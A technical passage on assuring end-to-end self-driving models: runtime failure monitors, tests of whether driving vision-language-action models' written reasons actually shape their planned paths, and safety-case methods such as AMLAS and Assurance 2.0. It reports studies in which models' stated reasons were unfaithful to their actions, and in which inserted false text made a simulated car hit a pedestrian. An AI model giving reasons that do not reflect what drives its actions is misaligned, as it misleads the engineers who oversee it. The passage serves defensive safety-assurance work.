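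*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor and a response together. The monitor predicts where the car and nearby road users will be over the next three seconds. If enough recent checks find a hazard, simpler rule-based software takes over, slows the car and steers round obstacles. It returns control after 20 clear checks in a row.

The number of checks matters a great deal. The researchers varied it on ten routes with UniAD:

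| Hazardous checks needed | Takeovers that were necessary | Failures preceded by a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% |

Using perception from camera images, ARGUS reduced collisions per kilometre on Bench2Drive by an average of 51% across UniAD, VAD and a third model. With ARGUS, UniAD's rate fell from 10.7 to 4.9, which is still far too high for road use.

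The experiment has two limitations. The rule-based driver assumes braking of 20 m/s², more than twice what police thought possible on the road in Tempe, so it may start to brake too late in a real car. Each check took about 0.37 seconds, mostly to build the bird's-eye view. At that speed, a real car running four checks one after another would need about 1.5 seconds, longer than SRP's average warning time on DriveTransformer.

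To test a monitor and its response, an engineer should run every scenario twice from the same starting conditions, once with the response disabled.

| Response disabled | Response enabled | What the pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | The response prevented a crash |
| Crash | Crash | The alert was missing or late, or the response was too weak |
| No crash | Crash | The response caused a crash |
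| No crash | No crash | Any intervention was unnecessary |

Without the pairs, a response that prevented a crash would make a correct alert look false. She should repeat each pair with different random seeds, include traffic behind the car, and also trigger the same number of responses at random moments. If random braking prevents nearly as many crashes, the benefit comes from driving more slowly and not from the monitor.

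A single score can help to choose between monitors. *ReAP* (2026), which presents a failure monitor for learned control models, uses a score that rewards early warnings and penalises misses and false alarms. A safety case should still report each of these measures separately, along with how often the fallback takes over. In one experiment on faulty planners in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fallback took over an average of about 30 times with a monitor of the car's current state and about 3 times with a monitor that predicted driving risk.

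### Evidence from real roads

The nuScenes results come from real streets, but the tests were open-loop. Xiong and colleagues came closer to closed-loop testing on real streets by using NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates new camera images from real recorded scenes as the car moves. When RiskMonitor's alerts made the car brake to a standstill, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. NeuroNCAP's designers made every scenario dangerous, so the result is much stronger evidence about missed hazards than about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

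None of these studies let a monitor control a car on a public road. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work by Kuhn and colleagues, who used the car's state, the number of detected objects and the planned paths to predict disengagements, the moments when the automated system gives up control. That approach also used no hidden activations.

A company could collect better evidence by running a monitor silently in its existing fleet. Engineers would count alerts per hour on ordinary drives and check how many sudden stops, human takeovers and near misses the monitor warned of, and how early. By the earlier counting rule, they would need 29 independent failures, all with timely warnings, to claim with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures. A good fleet may take years to produce 29 serious failures, so most of them will have to come from simulators and test tracks, while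 the false-alarm rate will have to come from road driving.

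## Testing whether a model's stated reasons drive its actions

A driving vision-language-action model writes a reason for each path it plans, such as "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". An engineer can easily compare the reason with the camera images and the path, but she can't tell from this whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it influenced the path. To test this, researchers have changed the text or the images and measured how the path changed. The results vary a lot between models.

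### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that works in three steps:

1. An encoder converts recent images from several cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. The language model takes in these tokens and the car's recent motion, and writes the reason one token at a time.
3. A path generator produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, and a formula converts them into positions.

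If $x$ stands for the images and motion, $c$ for the text and $a$ for the path, the probability of a particular text and path is

$$p(c, a \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\;p(a \mid c, x)$$

The last term contains both $c$ and $x$, so the path can depend on the text, the images, or both. The design lets the reason affect the path but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model must use the images directly to some extent, because "stop for the pedestrian" doesn't give the pedestrian's position. At most, the text can determine which manoeuvre the car makes.

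Nvidia trained the model on sentences it calls chains of causation. To produce one, a labeller (a person or another model) finds the moment in a recorded drive when the human driver made a decision. The labeller chooses at most one of seven speed decisions and at most one of eight steering decisions, then adds only the causes visible up to that moment. These rules exclude vague advice such as "be cautious". The sentences record a labeller's opinion of why a human driver acted, so a model can learn to write them without learning to report its own computation.

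Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving good reasons and for agreement between its reasons and its path. It reports that this improved reasoning quality, as graded by another AI model, by 45% and agreement by 37%. A later version, Alpamayo 1.5, was also trained this way, according to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).

### Four questions about a stated reason

| Question | For "stop for the pedestrian" | How an engineer can check |
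|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is there a pedestrian in the car's way? | Compare the text with the images |
| Coherence | Does the reason support stopping, without contradicting itself? | Read the text |
| Match | Does the planned path stop? | Compare the text with the path |
| Influence | Would the path be different if the text were? | Change the text, keep the images, and rerun the path generator |

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 texts that Alpamayo 1.5 generated in a simulator built from real drives. They judged 100 reliable, meaning true of the scene, safe to follow and coherent. Of the other 50, 43 contained a claim that the images didn't support, seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent, with some failing on two counts. Forty of the 52 texts about following another car were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about lane changes and three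 of eight about yielding. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

Coherence varies between models. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that 14.3% of the inspected texts from ORION, another research model, were self-contradictory, compared with less than 0.2% for Nvidia's models. ORION's texts were also less truthful. When they mentioned a traffic light that was red and less than 10 metres away, they gave the right colour only 54% of the time.

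The studies seem to disagree on whether the path matches the text. Yu and colleagues found that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable texts. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took every text that stated a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. It did in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is no better than chance. For a third model, AutoVLA, it did in 187 of 202.

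The near-chance result probably understates the agreement between text and path. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to nudge left around a rubbish bin while the road curved right. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading, so a simple left-or-right count would treat it as contradicting the text. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as the text stated. AutoVLA's high score may overstate the link between its text and its path, because the model receives a driving instruction that both could follow independently.

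### What happens when researchers change the text

Manalu and colleagues tested influence directly in four models. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's text with an edited version and generated a new path. Since any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

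Here $D$ is the average distance between two paths, and $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path that follows from the model's own text. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres.

The table gives the average effects in metres. For comparison, the last row shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

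| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision ("nudge right" becomes "nudge left") | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Negate the decision using a fixed template | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Replace the text with meaningless filler | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Delete the text | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
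| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when their text was removed than when its meaning was changed. They evidently depend more on having text in the expected form than on what it means, so their stated reasons explain little about their paths. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, while Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the rewritten decision. Manalu and colleagues say that the version of R1 they tested had not been through the reinforcement learning stage, which may account for the difference.

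Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can apparently choose much the same path from the images alone, although false text can make it choose a different one. This is consistent with earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning and concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of planning.

Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and action weak because even the largest effect of changing the text was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is hard to interpret. A model without cameras cannot see the road, whereas a model that fully followed a change from "nudge right" to "nudge left" would move the path by only a metre or two. But changing "stop" to "proceed" should move the end of a path by tens of metres, and the average movement for the rewritten decisions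 was 2.1 metres. It would be better to compare each movement with how far the path should have moved if the model had followed the new text. The researchers' measure also ignores direction, so it counts a path that moved the wrong way as a response.

They then changed the images and let the model write a new text. For each scene, they found the object the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and used editing software to remove it from every camera view, along with its shadows and reflections. They checked the edits by hand and discarded the poor ones, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

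None of the new texts cited the missing object, which suggests that the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from describing a nudge right around a truck to a nudge left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers judged these cases by inspection and didn't report how often they occurred or how far removing an object moved the path. The experiment therefore shows that the text and path can disagree, but not how often the named object was the real cause of the path.

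### False reasons that change the driving

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber describe Alpamayo 1.5's text as strongly causal. They tested the model in the CARLA driving simulator, on a straight road with no traffic, and repeatedly replaced its text with a false reason to brake for a pedestrian. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 14.9 metres less than it did with the model's own text. With a false report of a car ahead, it travelled 20.1 metres less.

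On another empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 produced text describing obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals, and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. The text therefore influenced the driving, even though it was false.

In their most worrying test, the researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting text describing the road as clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it used its own text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, the car given false text hit them in three out of four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text made no difference.

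ORION gave the opposite result. Its text and path agreed in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance, which was more consistent than Nvidia's models. But shuffling the words of a text that made it slow down hardly changed the effect, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed it almost twice as much. The text and path agreed because both responded to the same images, so an engineer who checked only for agreement would have wrongly trusted ORION's reasons over those of Nvidia's models.

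The two studies reach different conclusions but largely agree on the models. Both found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text, that Alpamayo-R1 does so less, and that ORION hardly does. Nguyen and colleagues, who treat their figures as upper bounds, probably found larger effects because CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to Nvidia's models, which may make the models rely more on the text.

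### A worked example: "stop for the pedestrian"

Suppose a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is in the road, a lead car has stopped and the light is red. The text reads "stop for the pedestrian", and the car stops. The reason is true and coherent, and it matches the path. An engineer edits the recorded images, one change at a time, and lets the model write a new text and plan a new path. If only one of the three things matters to the model, she will see one of these patterns:

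| Edit | Pedestrian is the cause | Lead car is the cause | Red light is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian | Drives on | Stops | Stops |
| Remove the lead car | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| Turn the light green | Stops | Stops | Drives on |

A good driver would stop for a lead car, a red light or a pedestrian, so a good model should still stop when an engineer removes any one of them from the scene. A model that responded to the lead car and the light but ignored pedestrians would also stop each time. To tell these models apart, the engineer removes the lead car and turns the light green together, leaving only the pedestrian. If the car now drives on, the pedestrian did not cause the original stop, contrary to the model's stated reason, and the engineer has found a serious fault. If it stops, she removes the pedestrian as well, to confirm that the car would otherwise have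 driven on.

The new texts won't show which of the three things the model was responding to. When she removes the pedestrian, the model may write "stop for the red light" and stop again. Both texts are true and match the path, whichever it was responding to.

She still doesn't know whether the text had any influence. With only the pedestrian left in the scene, she keeps the images fixed and replaces the text with "keep going because the road is clear". She also tries a paraphrase of the original text as a control.

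| With only the pedestrian in the scene | Path after the false text | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops | Stops | The pedestrian causes the stop through the images, and the text isn't needed |
| The car stops | Drives on | The text influences the stop, so a false text could cause a crash |
| The car drives on | Drives on | The pedestrian doesn't make the car stop, whatever the original text said |

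The top row is the best result for a claim that the car stops for pedestrians, even though the text did not affect the car's actions. The text's influence matters if the engineer wants to use the text to control the car, or if she needs to know what a mistake in the text could do. As with edits to test hidden features, she also needs control edits and many scenes before she can generalise.

### Training a model to give consistent reasons

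In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) asked whether training that improves a model's driving also improves its stated reasons. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo models from before and after reinforcement learning. A human annotator judged whether the two models' stated reasons differed and whether each model's reasons were true of the scene. The later model's path was often closer to the human driver's even when its stated reasons were no better, or worse. This suggests that a model's path can improve when its stated reasons don't, but because the comparison is between two different models, it doesn't measure how much the stated reasons influence the path in either one.

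The researchers then built a critic, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistent reasoning. Their own driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, and then plans a path. Pinocchio makes five checks:

- The description fits the image.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the manoeuvre.
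- The path also fits the justification directly.

Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These labels matched the majority judgment of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87%. It did worst, at 78%, on checking whether the justification follows from the description.

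During reinforcement learning, the driving model received one reward for a small path error and another equal to the sum of $\ln c_i$, where $c_i$ is Pinocchio's estimated probability that the model passes check $i$. A low probability on a single check sharply reduces this second reward. For example, five probabilities of 0.9 give a sum of −0.53, which drops to −2.72 if one of them falls to 0.1.

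The researchers trained the models on American roads and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The last three columns show how often Gemini judged the outputs consistent.

| Training | Path error | Description fits the image | Path fits the justification | Passes all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Plus reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
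| Plus rewards for accuracy and for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Plus rewards for accuracy and from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent model, with a path error about 4% larger than that of the model rewarded only for accuracy. Nearly two in five outputs still failed at least one check. Gemini supplied Pinocchio's training labels and also evaluated the results, so some of the gain in consistency may reflect Gemini's biases.

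Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 German scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of them, which they describe as 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More importantly, every model tested failed in more than 90% of the scenes. None had been trained on AI-generated images, which may explain some of the failures.

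Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, as they define it, but not sufficient. A model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text, much as ORION does. Their test of the trained model was also open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would drive more safely.

### Checking text against path during driving

A mismatch between text and path can be a useful warning even if the text has no influence on the path, because two outputs of one model disagree. Yu and colleagues built monitors to detect such mismatches in Alpamayo 1.5. Their simplest monitor translates the text and the path into labels such as "turn left" and compares them. The others give the text and the path's coordinates to an AI model, the judge, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alert. The best version, the lane-aware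 monitor, also gives the judge the path's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map.

They tested the monitors on the 100 reliable texts, 26 of which didn't match their paths.

| Monitor | Mismatches detected, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label comparison | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
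| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Lane information made a large difference. Without it, Opus 5.5 detected 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms. Judging the plans fast enough is a harder problem, because Alpamayo 1.5 produces a new one every tenth of a second. Of the judges timed, only Jev 1.14 could roughly keep up, and it raised false alarms on 30% of the matching pairs. With Qwen3.5-4B, requiring two alerts in a row raised the share of alerts that were correct from 58% to 88%, but cut the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

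The researchers rated seven of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 matching paths (3%). The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatched paths with each of the four judges. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, because many mismatches are harmless.

The monitor can't be expected to detect an unsafe path that matches its text. Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their text, as did five of the 15 that the researchers collected separately from hazardous scenes. In all seven, the stated manoeuvre was safe, but the car would have carried it out dangerously.

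Text and path can also agree when both are wrong. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated a written plan to nudge left and overtake, although a car was coming the other way. A path that nudged left would match this text. Eight of the 50 unreliable texts came with unsafe paths, but Yu and colleagues excluded all 50 from the monitor tests, so it is unknown how many of the eight would have passed the monitor. In the Tempe crash, text reading "keep speed because the bicycle is staying in the next lane" would have matched the car's path until about a second and a half before the impact.

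On the road, no human annotator would remove unreliable texts in advance, so the monitor would do worse than in this test. The test also doesn't show any effect on driving, because the researchers ran the monitors on recorded outputs and no alert changed what the car did.

### The case for and against written reasons

Written reasons are easy to review at scale. An engineer can search a million of them for "school bus" in seconds, but a hidden feature for school buses may not exist or may take weeks to confirm. Language can also describe situations that nobody listed in advance. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree blocking the lane, which the car may go round because the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed. An object list might record the tree only as an obstacle.

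Training a model to write reasons may also improve its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, and 35% fewer departures from the road in simulation. These results, which are Nvidia's own, support using language in training, but a reason can help a model learn without accurately explaining any particular decision.

The main argument against relying on a model's written reasons is that false ones read as smoothly as true ones. A reviewer who sees a plausible reason for a safe stop has little motive to investigate further, and may become more confident without learning why the car stopped. Rewarding the model when its text matches the car's path could make this worse, if the model learns to write whatever fits the path. A monitor would then find fewer mismatches, but reviewers would know no more about why the car acted.

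Nguyen and colleagues also point out that if the text strongly influences the path, an invented obstacle or a missed pedestrian in the text can cause a crash. Mistakes do less harm when the text has little influence, but the text is then a poor guide to the car's behaviour.

A false stated reason wastes a few minutes when an engineer is searching for unusual drives, but it could lead her to repair the wrong fault when she is investigating a near miss. For example, if she accepts "stop for the pedestrian" when the car stopped for the vehicle in front, she could miss a fault that appears only when a pedestrian crosses an otherwise empty road.

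## Writing and assessing the safety argument

To turn the results of deletion tests, feature interventions and monitor trials into a safety argument, an engineer has to state which claim each result supports, what could make the inference wrong, and how she has dealt with that possibility. Several teams have published templates for this work, but the templates give little guidance on evidence from inside a driving model.

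### AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components

The York programme that funded the SAX project also produced AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument:

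1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can measure on the model.
3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model, recording the main decisions and why the developers made them.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the vehicle and test it there.

The second stage is often the hardest. In the guidance's example, the vehicle must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. This becomes a requirement that each box the model draws be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process generates.

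A claim about the vehicle's reason for stopping does not fit easily into this process. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. The engineer can instead rewrite the reason as a robustness requirement, which is also easier to test: the vehicle must stop at red lights just as reliably when no car ahead is stopping.

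AMLAS covers only the learned component and concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before release. That component might be the pedestrian detector in a modular stack, but in an end-to-end model it does nearly all the driving. An end-to-end model may produce no pedestrian detections to measure unless its designers have added an output for them.

### Ward and Habli's pattern for interpretability

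*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a reusable argument that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The argument depends on having the right method, context and format. The table applies the pattern to a vehicle stopping at a red light.

| Part of the pattern | What the engineer must show | For the red light |
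|---|---|---|
| Method: type | It explains the right thing | It identifies what made the car stop, which a list of detected objects cannot do |
| Method: faithfulness | It reflects how the model works | Changing the light changes the plan |
| Context: time | People get the explanation when they need it | Before release, and after an incident |
| Context: setting | People can use it where they work | It appears in the tool that engineers use to review tests |
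| Context: audience | It reaches the right people | Safety engineers and assessors |
| Format | They can understand it | Two planned paths side by side, one for red and one for green |

Ward and Habli's example is a medical system in which one neural network turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types and a second network makes a diagnosis from the map. They call the explanation clearly faithful because it is the structure of the system itself. That is reasonable for the order of the steps, but they accept that neither network is interpreted, so the second could rely on details of the map that a clinician would never notice, just as a planner can use information that leaks through a concept bottleneck.

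The pattern is useful mainly because it separates faithfulness from format, which are easy to confuse when a display is persuasive. But a vehicle with an interpretable model can still run red lights, so the engineer has to connect the pattern to a claim about behaviour. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. Ward and Habli had not yet tried their pattern with practitioners.

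### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced a more demanding approach in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want most steps in the argument to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the main claim must be true too. The argument "the vehicle stopped in every test, so it stops at red lights" fails this standard. The engineer has to add a side claim, such as "the tests represent the roads where the vehicle will drive", which a critic can challenge.

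Assurance 2.0 also requires her to search for defeaters and write them down. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the vehicle ran a red light last Tuesday.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Perhaps the image editor turned the light green but left a red reflection on the wet road.
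- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. The tests may be sound, but if crossing traffic was present in all of them, the vehicle may have stopped for that traffic.

She must answer each defeater with further argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that safety engineers often deal with such doubts only implicitly. Recording the doubts is worthwhile because people are prone to confirmation bias when they judge their own arguments, as Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) point out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to build a counter-case. For example, she might ask a colleague to argue, as convincingly as possible, that the vehicle stops only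 because the car ahead does.

The aim is indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the judgement (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). Bloomfield and Rushby approach it by examining the argument's logic and probabilities, searching for objections and assessing the remaining risks. Indefeasible confidence is a very high standard for a learned driving model, and an engineer is more likely to meet it with a narrow claim than a broad one.

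Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat probability as an additional tool, and one of the results they use is the Fréchet bound. Suppose a claim needs $n$ supporting claims to be true, and the engineer thinks each has probability $p_i$. If she doesn't know how they depend on one another, the probability that all are true could be as low as

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

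or zero, if this is negative. Three supporting claims at 95% each therefore guarantee only 85%. These are judgements about whether each claim is true. The 95% in the formula for failure-free trials has a different meaning, so she can't simply copy it into this sum.

### What Warwick and Wayve applied to end-to-end driving

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end driving system. They divided its development into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating vehicles on the road. For each stage they considered the people, machines, methods, materials and working environment, and how to measure the quality of each. This gives ten parts per stage, or at least 150 in total.

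Small doubts add up quickly in a safety case of this size. If the main claim needed all 150 parts, and each had a 99% chance of being sound, the probability that all were sound could be as low as zero. Even if the parts were independent, it would be 22%.

The paper presents three portions of the case.

| Portion | Evidence | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used to set requirements | Requirements documents, change logs | Reviews, audits and a scoring method for datasets |
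| People who test the system | CVs of managers, engineers and developers | A check of qualifications and experience |
| Methods used after release | Written procedures for monitoring, incidents and updates | Audits against standards for automated driving and cybersecurity |

The published portions contain no interpretability evidence, such as intermediate outputs, probes, features or stated reasons, and no driving results. They fill only three of the team's 15 worksheets, so the rest of the case may contain some of these. Results on red lights would fit among the materials of the testing stages, because the researchers count test results as materials.

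The worksheets also have no column for defeaters, although the paper treats them as central to Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that including doubts could make the diagram massive and that their mostly qualitative checks are not enough for complex evidence. Their framework is a good way to find missing paperwork, but it is much less help to an engineer deciding whether a network stops the vehicle for the right reason.

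### A worked argument about red lights

The argument below supports the claim that an imaginary vehicle stops at red lights because of the light, not because the car ahead stops. The "car ahead" feature that influenced GTRS's traffic-light score is a reason to doubt such a claim. The claim applies only within the vehicle's operational design domain, which is city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day, in dry or wet weather. All the vehicle's test results are illustrative.

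The engineer first replaces "because of the light" with four claims she can test.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The vehicle stops at more than 99% of red lights when no car ahead is stopping | Closed-loop simulation, with a sample repeated on a test track |
| Changing only the light changes the plan, and removing a stopped car at a red light doesn't | Edited recordings of real junctions |
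| The planner uses internal information about the light | Feature interventions |
| If the planner misses a red light, a monitor detects the error in time to stop | Monitor trials |

The fourth claim is about limiting the harm if the other three turn out to be wrong. It doesn't help to show why the vehicle stops, so the engineer should keep it in a separate branch of the argument.

#### Varying the light and the car ahead

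She then works out which scenarios would expose a planner that only copies the car ahead.

| Light | Car ahead | Good planner | Planner that copies the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Red | None | Stops | Drives on |
| Red | Drives through the red light | Stops | Drives on |
| Green | None | Drives on | Drives on |
| Green | Broken down | Stops | Stops |

The two planners differ only in the second and third rows. The fourth row is still needed because a planner that stopped at every junction would pass the second and third.

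She begins with 200 recordings in which the vehicle stops at a red light behind another car. In one set of edits she removes the car ahead. The planner still stops the vehicle in 196 scenes, but in the other four its path runs through the red light. Each of these is a possible counterexample, so she investigates all four before using the other 196. In one, the editor had erased part of the traffic light along with the car. She rebuilds the other three in a simulator, where the vehicle brakes late but stops before the line.

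In a second set of edits, she removes the car and turns the light green. The planner now drives on in 188 of the 200 scenes. Some of the remaining 12 have pedestrians near the crossing, which may be a good reason to stop. Control edits, such as darkening the image, move the path by an average of 0.3 metres, far less than the difference between stopping and driving on.

#### Intervening on features

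The engineer next finds a feature that is strong at red lights. In 200 scenes with a red light and no car ahead, she sets the feature to its strength in a matching scene with a green light. The planner drives on in 150 scenes and still stops in 50. When she changes other features of similar strength, it drives on in only one scene. Changing the "car ahead" feature makes no difference.

The planner evidently uses the red-light feature in most of these scenes, but information about the light, or something associated with it, also reaches the plan by another route. This helps her decide what to test next. For example, if the feature is weak when a light hangs on a wire instead of standing on a pole, she should add more hanging lights to her tests.

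#### Counting closed-loop trials

In the simulator, the vehicle stops at all 299 different junctions that it approaches with a red light and no car ahead. It also stops at all of another 299 that it approaches behind a car that drives through the red light.

Each set supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1% in scenarios like those she simulated. If she had split a single set of 299 between the two situations, she could have claimed only a rate below about 2% for each. Similarly, if only 20 of the 299 approaches were on wet roads, she can claim only that the failure rate on those roads is below 14%.

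These trials are good at exposing a planner that copies other cars. A planner that ran even 5% of red lights in these scenarios would have less than a one in four million chance of passing 299 independent trials. The trials are much weaker evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to release. A taxi that reached 20 red lights a day at the front of the queue, and ran 1% of them, would run one every five days. Supporting a claim that it runs fewer than one in 100,000 red lights would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

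A simulator could run that many approaches, provided it matches the road closely enough. The engineer repeats 30 of them on a test track with a real traffic light and compares the stopping positions. Thirty successes alone would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%, so they are mainly useful for checking the simulator. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also warn in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

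#### Adding a monitor

The monitor uses a separate camera and detector to read the traffic light, and raises an alert if the planned path crosses the stop line on red. The engineer makes the planner ignore the light in 200 simulated approaches. The monitor raises an alert in time for the vehicle to stop in 190 of them (95%).

Suppose the planner misses 1 in 100 red lights and the monitor misses 1 in 20. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1 in 2,000. But if low sun causes many of the planner's mistakes, it may blind the monitor's camera too. If the monitor misses half of the lights that the planner misses, both will miss 1 in 200, which is ten times as many.

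The forced failures can't show this, because the engineer caused them artificially and the light was still visible to the monitor. She needs to test the monitor on lights that the planner misses naturally, and her 598 successful trials contain none. She therefore has to search for difficult conditions, such as low sun, dirty lenses and partly broken lights, until the planner fails.

### The defeaters and their answers

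The engineer now lists what could make the argument fail, what would answer each objection and what her evidence leaves open.

| Defeater | Answer it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The edits are unrealistic | Control edits, a separate detector to check each image, and agreement with the simulator | Flaws that affect the planner but not the detector |
| The explanation is unfaithful | Interventions on the feature, with controls and new scenes | The 50 scenes in which the vehicle stopped anyway |
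| The trials are not independent | Different junctions and drives, with a count of each | All the trials share one simulator |
| Nobody tested an important condition | A list of conditions, with enough trials in each | Only 20 wet approaches in each set, and conditions missing from the list |
| The released model is a different version | A record that identifies the tested software, and new tests after a change | Nothing, until the next update |
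| The monitor fails together with the planner | Different sensors, and tests on the planner's natural failures | Too few natural failures |
| The vehicle responds to another sign of a red light | Trials that vary each sign separately | The engineer has varied only the light and the car ahead |

Runs can fail to be independent without anyone noticing. Suppose she had instead tested 23 junctions 13 times each, with small changes in speed. She would still have 299 runs, but if success depended entirely on the junction's layout, she would have 23 independent trials, which would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 12%.

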